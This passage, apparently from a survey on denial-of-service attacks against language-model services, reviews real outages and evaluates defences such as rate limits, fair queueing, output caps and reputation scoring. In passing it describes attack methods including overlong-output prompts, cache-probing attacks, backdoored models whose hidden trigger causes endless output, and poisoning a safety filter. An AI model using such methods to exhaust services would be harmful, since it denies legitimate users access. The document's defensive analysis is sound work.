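Attackers have hit real AI services, but nobody appears to have publicly traced an outage to the prompt-based attacks in the research papers. The best-documented attacks, on DeepSeek in January 2025, were mostly conventional floods of network traffic and web requests. In 2026, no provider or official body seems to have confirmed that a DoS attack took a model service down. Providers mostly attributed the outages they explained that year to faulty updates, network failures and misrouted traffic.

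### ChatGPT in November 2023: a suspected attack

The outage that OpenAI linked to DDoS-like traffic came in a week when ChatGPT also had an unusual number of real users. OpenAI had just announced new features at its developer conference. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that use of the new features was "far exceeding" expectations. OpenAI was releasing them in stages and expected more instability. According to The Stack, Altman had attributed the outages to this demand before the company mentioned an attack.

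A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but this proves little, since anyone can take credit for an outage that is already in the news. Both explanations could also be true. If real customers had already brought the service close to capacity, a fairly small attack could have overloaded it.

OpenAI listed four affected products: ChatGPT, the API, Playground (a page where developers try out models) and Labs. Labs then hosted the image generator DALL-E, which ran on a different model, so a shortage of GPUs for text wouldn't by itself explain why Labs failed too. A problem in something all four products shared, such as the network or the login system, would better explain the outage. This is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI didn't specify in its log which part the traffic overwhelmed.

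### DeepSeek in January 2025: real attacks, uncertain damage

A week after releasing R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, DeepSeek (2025) opened an incident at 21:33 Beijing time on January 27. Less than three hours later, it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, though existing users could still log in. It kept the incident open until February 8. The company never specified the kind of attack and did not answer questions, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025).

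*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, reports three waves of attack on the network address of DeepSeek's API between January 25 and 27, lasting 35 minutes on average. It also reports two waves on the address of DeepSeek's chatbot, on January 20 and 25, which lasted over an hour on average. Most were reflection attacks, which fill a network link and never reach the model. They used NTP, Memcached and SSDP, a protocol that home devices use to find one another.

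The other company, XLab, said that on January 27 and 28 the attackers switched mainly to web requests that imitated normal users and came through hundreds or thousands of intermediary addresses, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). XLab said these requests were much harder to filter than the reflection attacks and affected registration. From 03:00 on January 28, they came with many attempts to guess passwords. On January 30, XLab saw at least two botnets join in, with over 100 times as many attack commands as on January 28, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

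So the attackers targeted the network, the web servers and the login system. They may also have reached the model, because a web request that imitates a user could contain a prompt. But neither company reported any prompts, and a request from someone who isn't logged in normally wouldn't reach the GPUs.

It is less clear how much of the outage these attacks caused. Before the incident, the last wave that NSFOCUS recorded began at 18:09 on January 27. If it lasted the average 35 minutes, it ended nearly three hours before DeepSeek opened its incident. XLab put the peak between 03:00 and 04:00 the next morning, several hours after users first had trouble, although the web-request attacks it recorded had started at some point on the 27th.

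DeepSeek limited new registrations, which doesn't fit a reflection attack either, because such an attack needs no account. Global Times reported that only people with Chinese phone numbers could still register. That limit would make sense if attackers were flooding the registration page or creating accounts, or if too many real people were signing up. DeepSeek's app had become the most popular free one in Apple's store. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Magazine UK that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its legitimate traffic and presented the outage as an attack. Two companies saw attacks, so DeepSeek probably didn't invent them, but real users may still have caused much of the disruption.

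NSFOCUS went further and described the attackers as overseas professionals, partly because they quickly followed DeepSeek to a new network address. But anyone can look up a website's current address. NSFOCUS also listed the United States, Britain and Australia as the main sources of the attack infrastructure. In a reflection attack, though, the traffic comes from servers that the attacker exploits, so their location is weak evidence of where the attacker is.

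### Overload and faults without an attacker

Several of OpenAI's outages in 2026 would have looked like attacks to anyone outside the company.

On July 14, people couldn't load ChatGPT on the web, start a chat or sign in for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explained that a change to its traffic routing had sent far too many users to a small part of its capacity. The overload happened without any extra traffic.

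An outage on June 2 was closer to a DoS attack, but the cause was internal. A faulty configuration made one of OpenAI's own services connect repeatedly to a shared system until it had used up capacity that other services needed. Users of Codex, the company's coding tool, got the error code for sending too many requests, although they hadn't. Some API customers waited longer than usual for answers to begin. According to OpenAI (2026), this delay arose before the model began processing, so an outsider measuring time to first token could have wrongly concluded that the GPUs were overloaded.

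On July 23, protection against DDoS attacks caused an outage at OpenAI. A company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure had cut off one region by mistake during network maintenance. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but then the supplier's automated DDoS protection came on in more regions and dropped traffic. Engineers had to get the protection lifted, and full recovery took until about 2:26 p.m. OpenAI (2026) doesn't say what set it off. Perhaps the traffic that engineers had moved to other regions, or the rush of users coming back, looked like a flood.

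Other outages had nothing to do with capacity. OpenAI (2026) reported that, two days later, an incompatible update stopped people from logging in, and a bug in the deployment system reinstalled the update after engineers had removed it. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes two days of errors in March to poor network performance between parts of the company's serving system.

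### The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of September 3. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, published that day, found no common cause. Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, while ChatGPT's began more than an hour later. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged any.

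The companies later gave separate explanations, collected in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue", and OpenAI cited a routing error that began at 14:43 UTC. None of the companies mentioned an attack in these explanations.

A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. They began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis failure. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI, but Anthropic hadn't said whether the Memphis failure caused its own problem.

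One outage can also lead to another without any shared equipment, because many businesses switch to a second provider when the first fails. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) discusses this strategy. Customers leaving Claude and Grok could in principle overload ChatGPT, but OpenAI's explanation gives no sign that this happened.

### How common outages are

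Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted bad days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, using reports from Americans on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. A bad day was one when a service got more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives totals of 6 bad days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Four services over 90 days could have had 360 bad days, so 51 is about one in seven.

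Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude's share is probably due in large part to how Ookla counted. The median covers the whole period from January 2025 to April 2026, and Claude got almost no reports in early 2025 because it had far fewer users. Suppose a service's median is 100 reports a day, so a day needs more than 1,000 to count. A fault that drew 300 reports in early 2025 wouldn't count, but the same fault a year later, with five times as many users, would draw 1,500 reports and be counted. The rise from 6 to 51 therefore partly reflects growth in use.

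Ookla's count doesn't identify causes. A botnet, a product launch and a bad update all make people report problems.

Other outage statistics need similar care. When DeepSeek had a partial outage in October 2026, International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) cited a tracker that had recorded 12 incidents in 30 days, totaling about 67 minutes of disruption. The tracker also listed the longest incident as about three hours. The total and the longest duration can both be right only if the tracker counts a partial outage as less than its full length.

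### Fifteen thousand accounts that weren't trying to break anything

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that more than 15,000 accounts had taken part in a campaign against ChatGPT that July. The purpose was distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers, although The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) calls the campaign a "huge attack on the chatbot". OpenAI blamed the Chinese company Moonshot AI for at least part of it. The campaign began at low volume in early July and grew through the month until OpenAI disrupted it on July 28. OpenAI closed the suspect accounts and fixed bugs that had exposed the model's hidden reasoning.

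An outage would only have slowed the copying. ChatGPT had outages on July 14, 23 and 25, during the campaign, but OpenAI traced all three to the errors described above. Someone who knew only about the accounts and the outages could easily have thought the two were connected.

The campaign does show that one operation can gather as many accounts as a DoS attack would need. In the earlier example, 2,400 accounts sending ten requests a minute could keep 1,000 GPUs busy generating long answers. At the same rate, 15,000 accounts could occupy about 6,000 GPUs. This assumes that all 15,000 are active at once, which may never have happened in the campaign, and that the service doesn't notice.

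### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Security companies can watch for reflection attacks, which pass through third parties' servers, and for botnet attacks, because a botnet's operator has to send it commands. XLab counted attack commands this way. A prompt is much harder for outsiders to see because it goes over an encrypted connection straight to the provider. The public record would therefore consist mostly of network attacks even if prompt-based attacks were just as common.

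Proving that long answers caused an outage would require knowing how long the answers were, which accounts requested them and how full the KV cache was. Only the provider has this data, and the incident reports above include none of it. A provider may also have reasons to be vague, since blaming an attacker is less embarrassing than admitting to a shortage of GPUs, and describing a successful attack in detail could help the next attacker.

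An attack around the time of an outage is also weak evidence that the attack caused it. Cloudflare blocked about 8,200 network attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026, and 96% of them ended within ten minutes. A prominent service may well be attacked on the day of an outage, but it may also be attacked on days when it works normally.

When ChatGPT launched, it drew so many people that OpenAI's engineers mistook the legitimate traffic for a DDoS attack, according to The Stack.

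The lack of a known case could also mean that few people have tried. Someone who wants to take a chatbot offline can pay for a conventional flood without knowing anything about language models. Cloudflare associates many of the short attacks it sees with "booter" services, which carry out DDoS attacks for hire. Small companies that run their own models are easier to overload than large providers, but their outages rarely make the news. If an attack only runs up a company's bill, there may be no outage to report.

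## Which defences work, and what do they cost legitimate users?

The best-documented attacks on AI companies have been floods of network traffic, which the companies can defend against as any website does. A filter in front of the service drops packets and connections that look like part of an attack before they reach the company's own servers. It does little against well-formed prompts from a paying customer, because a request for a recipe and a request for 100,000 tokens of gibberish arrive over the same kind of encrypted connection. Filters can also drop legitimate traffic, as when a supplier's DDoS protection prolonged OpenAI's outage on July 23, 2026.

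### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

Once traffic has passed the filter, a service can limit how much each customer uses. OpenAI cites malicious floods as one reason for its API rate limits. It limits both requests and tokens, and a customer who reaches either limit has to stop. A limit on requests alone would still allow very heavy use, because one request can require hundreds of times as much work as another.

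Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation page (December 2026) lists separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The lowest standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A customer whose answers average 400 tokens reaches the output limit at 250 requests a minute, and one whose answers average 20,000 tokens reaches it at five. Without the output limit, 4,000 answers of 20,000 tokens would total 80 million tokens a minute, 800 times the limit.

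At the speed used in earlier examples, a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute allows 50 answers at once, less than half of what one GPU could handle. One organisation at this level could barely affect a large service. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 in the lowest standard tier. At $10 per million output tokens, a customer using the full output allowance would reach that cap in a little over eight hours. API access then stops until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit, so a company can lose access because someone else used its stolen key.

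OpenAI and Anthropic count output differently. OpenAI counts either the estimated input length or the maximum answer length the customer has allowed, whichever is larger, against the token limit. If the limit is 150,000 tokens a minute, ten requests that each allow a 15,000-token answer use it all up, even if each answer is only 400 tokens long. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so allowing a long answer doesn't use up any of the customer's limit. OpenAI's method limits the work before it starts, but customers who set the maximum too high can send fewer requests than their actual use would permit.

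Both companies also limit how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached 1 million input tokens a minute should add no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so growing to 10 million takes about an hour and a half. A sudden flood from one organisation would run into this limit, but so would a company whose product had just become popular.

An attacker can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic set their limits per organisation, so a customer gains nothing by adding users, but someone could still register many organisations. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raises the limits as they build up a history. OpenAI raises them as a customer's total purchases grow. This makes new accounts less useful to an attacker, but legitimate new customers also start with lower limits. Wang and colleagues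 say that if an attacker spread requests over several identities, per-account limits would slow their attack but not stop it. Limits tied to the real customer behind the accounts, to the payment method or to the whole service would still apply.

A service can limit its total load by rejecting requests, as OpenAI can do with an "overloaded" error when a model has too much work. Quick rejection keeps the queue short for requests already accepted, but it affects legitimate users as well as attackers. Rejected programs often try again, so OpenAI tells developers to wait longer after each failure and add a small random delay, which keeps the programs from all retrying at once. Failed requests also count towards a customer's limit.

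A maximum input length limits the prefill work and memory that one request can require. For Qwen3-8B, lowering the maximum from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 cuts the arithmetic for the largest possible input to about a ninth. The gain is smaller if the customer also has a fixed allowance of tokens per minute, because they can replace one input of 128,000 tokens with four of 32,000, which together need a little under half as much arithmetic. The limit also means that anyone analysing a long contract has to split it up. For some models, OpenAI instead sets a separate rate limit for long requests, so customers can still send them, but less often.

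### Fair shares of a busy GPU

Rate limits can waste capacity, because they reject requests even when the GPUs are idle. Fair queueing, which networks have long used for packets, gives each customer an equal share of a busy resource and lets others use whatever a customer leaves unused. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*.

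The Virtual Token Counter is a scheduler that keeps a running total for each customer. In tests, each input token added one point and each output token two, because output takes more computation to produce. Whenever the batch has room, the scheduler takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest total. The total rises with every token the model generates, so the scheduler doesn't have to predict an answer's length. If a customer returns after a break with a total below the lowest among those waiting, the scheduler raises it to that level. Otherwise someone could stay away for a day and then monopolise the GPU until their total caught up.

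Sheng and colleagues prove that if two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the points they receive differ by at most

2 × max(*w*ᵢₙ*L*, *w*ₒᵤₜ*M*).

Here *w*ᵢₙ and *w*ₒᵤₜ are the points for each input and output token, *L* is the longest input allowed, and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the batch's memory. For the 48 GB GPU in earlier examples, which holds about 180,000 tokens, the limit is 720,000 points, or 360,000 output tokens. At 4,000 tokens a second, the GPU generates that many in 90 seconds. The limit doesn't grow over time or with the number of requests either customer sends.

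In one test, a customer sent 30 requests a minute and saw almost no change in response time, even as another customer's rate kept rising past half of the server's capacity. In a second test, 27 clients shared a small model on one 24 GB GPU, with replayed traffic based on a public chatbot site. Under the Virtual Token Counter, response times rose sharply only for clients who sent more than their share, and the server processed 779 tokens a second, about the same as when it took requests in order of arrival. A limit of five requests a minute per client also protected light users, but throughput fell to 340 tokens a second. Raising the limit to 30 requests a minute brought throughput back up to 747 tokens a second but removed much of the protection.

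Fair queueing shares the GPU equally among accounts, so, like rate limits, it is weak against an attacker with many accounts. Suppose ten honest customers each need 5% of a GPU. If one hostile account joins them, an equal share is about 9%, and the honest customers still get what they need. If 90 hostile accounts join, an equal share is 1%, a fifth of what each honest customer needs.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of work. *Equinox* (2025) argues that users with equal token totals can get unequal treatment when one sends many short requests and another a few long ones. It proposes two counters, one for the service each user experiences and one for the resources they consume.

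### Protecting shared memory

The Virtual Token Counter chooses which request starts next, but it never interrupts an answer in progress. If an attacker's long answers already fill the KV cache, a fair queue can't admit new requests until some of those answers finish. Wang and colleagues expect fair queueing to remove most of the blocking at the head of the queue, but they expect text to keep arriving slowly because the GPU still has to reread everything in the cache. A very strict version could starve honest customers who send long documents.

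A memory quota limits how much of the cache each customer can fill, for example to 18,000 tokens out of 180,000. That limit would also block an honest customer's 32,000-token document, and ten hostile accounts could still fill the cache together. A quota can also leave memory idle when few customers are active.

Another change would let small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit in the free memory. Ten short questions would no longer wait behind a long document, but the document might wait indefinitely if small requests kept taking the memory it needs. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could send small requests to cause this delay. A scheduler could limit how many requests may pass the one at the front, but small requests would then sometimes still have to wait behind it.

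When memory runs out, the scheduler could evict the request using the most memory instead of the newest one. That request would often be the attacker's, but it could also belong to an honest user working on a long report. With Qwen3-8B, rebuilding the cache for 8,000 tokens takes more than 20 times as long as for 400, so mistakenly evicting a long request would delay its user more than evicting a short one. Wang and colleagues argue for all these changes from how the scheduler works and leave testing to later research.

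They did measure the effect of more hardware, by spreading a model over two, four and eight GPUs while keeping the attack at the same strength. Going from two to four greatly shortened other users' waits, because the attack no longer pushed the server into repeated evictions. With eight, the attack failed. By the earlier count, eight of these GPUs have room for about 2.2 million tokens of Qwen3-8B's cache, 12 times as many as one, because the eight share a single copy of the model's parameters. But a better-funded attacker could send more, and the operator has to pay for eight GPUs to run a model that fits on one.

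Sending text in larger pieces may help too. Fill and Squeeze estimates how full the cache is from small delays between output tokens, and larger pieces hide those delays. But users no longer see each word as the model writes it. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the full attack raised other users' average wait for a first token from the normal 0.15 seconds to 12.1 seconds. A version that didn't adapt to the cache still raised it to 3.6 seconds, so hiding the delays would probably weaken the attack without stopping it.

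### Output caps, timeouts and reasoning budgets

An output cap limits decode but not prefill, because the GPU has already processed the whole input by the time the first output token appears. In Chung and colleagues' CPU tests, the server became overloaded even though each request in the heavy load produced only one output token.

A cap also has to limit the work itself. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limiting the work that enters a computationally intensive stage and limiting only the results that leave it. If a chatbot let the model finish a 10,000-token answer but showed the user only the first 500 tokens, the cap would save no GPU time. vLLM's check on the size of audio files failed in much the same way because it ran too late.

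In the public chat data described earlier, 99% of answers had fewer than about 5,000 tokens. Lowering the cap from 128,000 tokens to 5,000 would reduce the longest possible answer by a factor of about 26. But a service that gives a million answers a day would cut off about 10,000 of them, mostly for people writing long reports or programs. Wang and colleagues consider strict length limits unsustainable because customers increasingly want models for long tasks. Operators can set different caps for different uses, such as a much lower cap for a shop's chatbot than for a programming tool.

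A timeout limits how long a request may run. With a 60-second limit, Qwen3-8B would have time to produce about 1,700 output tokens at its normal speed in the Fill and Squeeze tests, but only about 250 at the average delays under attack. The service would then cancel an ordinary 400-token answer less than two-thirds of the way through, and if the user's software tried again, the GPU would have to repeat the work. Timeouts suit an agent's commands better, since these can hang without producing any tokens.

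A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a model can use for reasoning before it answers. A cap on total output can cut off a reasoning model before it reaches an answer, while a separate budget leaves room for one. The right budget depends on the task. When o1 read short Wikipedia passages containing decoys, a budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens would have prevented most of the extra work, though the model might have used them all on the decoy and answered badly. The same budget would be far too small for competition maths.

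Capping each call separately doesn't limit the total for a chain of calls, so the agents with malicious tools could write several times the cap on one response. Limiting the total requires a budget for the whole task, shared by every call and every agent working on it.

The budget should also include input tokens, because an agent sends its growing history with each call. If an agent makes 20 calls and each adds 3,000 tokens to the history, it writes 60,000 tokens but sends 570,000 tokens of accumulated history. Prefix caching saves much of the GPU's work on the repeated text, but not the CPU's. Like other limits, a task budget can block legitimate users, because a long programming job may need as many tokens as an attack.

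### Adjusting the limits to each user

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a reputation score to avoid imposing the same cap on everyone. After each request, the system compares the request's running time, memory use, GPU use, input length and output length with those of past harmless requests. A request that looks abnormal lowers the user's score, and an ordinary one can raise it. The scheduler serves users with higher scores first, and users who have waited a long time gradually regain points.

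In the second stage, the score determines how long a user's answers may become:

*L*ₘᵢₙ + (*S* / *S*₀) × (*L*ₘₐₓ − *L*ₘᵢₙ).

*S* is the user's current score, *S*₀ is the starting score, *L*ₘₐₓ is the service's output cap and *L*ₘᵢₙ is twice the average length of an answer. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and an average answer of 200, a user who has lost half their points gets 2,248 tokens. Beyond that length, the software makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token more likely, so the model tends to finish the answer instead of breaking off.

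The researchers tested PD3F on six open models, running on Nvidia H100 GPUs with a cap of 4,096 output tokens. Ten ordinary users sent five requests each while attackers used AutoDoS, optimised prompts like those of Geiping and colleagues, or poisoned models. Under AutoDoS, the service completed ordinary users' requests at a rate nearly 500% higher with PD3F than when it handled requests in order of arrival, and about 200% higher than with round-robin scheduling, which gives each user a turn. By these figures, round-robin scheduling alone at least doubled the rate without detecting attacks.

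The 500% gain probably wouldn't carry over to a modern service. The researchers set the server to handle one request at a time to maximise the effect of their defence, so a long answer delayed every request behind it. Continuous batching already prevents this delay as long as the server has free slots and memory.

PD3F sometimes slowed the service when nobody was attacking it. With PD3F, Llama 3.1 70B completed ordinary requests 40% more slowly than when it took them in order of arrival. The other five models ranged from 5% slower to 24% faster. On standard questions, accuracy rose for one of three models and fell slightly for the other two, but with only 100 questions per subject, chance could explain changes of that size.

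Zhang and colleagues report that PD3F identified attacks with over 99% accuracy. But the ordinary users in their experiments asked maths problems, exam questions and small programming tasks, which have fairly short answers. The researchers describe how an honest request for a long text would look to the system, but report that none appeared in the experiments. The accuracy figure is therefore little evidence of how PD3F would treat users who request long texts, such as novelists. New users start with a full score, so an attacker who keeps opening accounts gets the full output cap each time.

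### Detecting attacks or limiting everyone

A common detector measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The table shows the perplexities Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary prompts and three kinds of attack.

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
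| Optimised gibberish | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| Requests to a poisoned model | 249 | 287 | 197 |

A filter that rejects improbable text easily catches the optimised gibberish. It misses AutoDoS, whose long, repetitive questions are more predictable than ordinary prompts. A filter that also rejected very predictable text might catch these questions, but an attacker could reword them.

Other detectors missed different attacks. When the same three models checked incoming prompts, they caught every AutoDoS prompt but none of the requests to poisoned models. Checking the answers instead, they caught all of those from poisoned models but at most half of the answers to AutoDoS prompts. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are even harder to detect, since detectors flagged them hardly more often than genuine competition problems.

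Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring each customer's ratio of output to input tokens and temporarily slowing or isolating customers who repeatedly get answers of the maximum length. The ratio alone is a poor signal, since the researchers' own plain-language attack prompts averaged only about 12 output tokens per input token, and an ordinary short question can easily exceed that. Repeatedly reaching the maximum length is better evidence of an attack, although someone generating long reports would do that too.

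Attackers can also use detection to deny service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes how an attacker could poison the training of a safety filter so that it rejects harmless requests, or only those containing a particular sentence. If a company uses that sentence in all its prompts, the filter blocks the company's customers.

A cap applies regardless of how a request is worded, so attackers can't evade it by rephrasing, but it also restricts legitimate use above the limit. Operators can set caps high enough for nearly all legitimate use, then use detection to slow suspicious customers rather than block them. Customers flagged by mistake then wait longer but keep their access.

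### Finding poisoned training examples

A company that fine-tunes a model can screen the training examples first. A check for unusually long answers should catch the poisoned example that Gao and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-4o. It would miss their shortest backdoor examples, but a check that every answer ends with the end-of-sequence (EOS) token would find those. The company's software could also add the token to each example.

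Rejecting every long training example would harm legitimate training, because models need some long examples to learn to write at length. Rejecting only answers that are both long and repetitive would spare most legitimate examples.

Screening training data can't help if the attacker trained the model and published it for others to download, so the operator has to test the model instead. A few requests to repeat something would have exposed the poisoned GPT-4o, because every such answer reached the output cap. The hidden trigger in Llama-2-7B would be much harder to find, since a tester would have to guess the phrase.

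PD3F's tests with poisoned models covered controls on a running service, not data screening. With its control on answer length, Llama 3.1 70B finished the mixed workload in about a third of the time it took without the control. A limit on the running service can contain a poisoned model even if nobody knows it is poisoned.

### Which classic defences carry over

Gu and colleagues list filtering, rate limits and spare capacity as the usual defences against classic attacks. They argue that defences against latency attacks belong in the model and the serving software, where an operator can limit the work each request causes. Their argument holds for attacks that cause overlong outputs, but an input flood is closer to an HTTP flood, so more of the older defences still help against it.

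| Classic defence | Against an input flood | Against overlong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network filtering | Removes malformed or obviously automated traffic | Almost no effect on ordinary-looking requests |
| Limit on requests | Helps, especially with a limit on tokens | Leaves each request free to cause a lot of work |
| Limit on message size | Limits prefill and memory per request | Little effect, since short prompts can have long answers |
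| Caching | Saves prefill on repeated text | Doesn't shorten decode |
| Spare capacity | Raises the volume an attacker needs | Raises the number of long answers an attacker needs |

Making senders solve puzzles or pay fees works against both kinds of attack only if the burden grows with the work each request creates. The puzzles that researchers proposed for secure connections have to come before the server does anything. They could be harder for longer inputs, but not for longer answers, because nobody knows the answer's length at that point. Billing for output tokens avoids this problem because the charge grows as the model writes.
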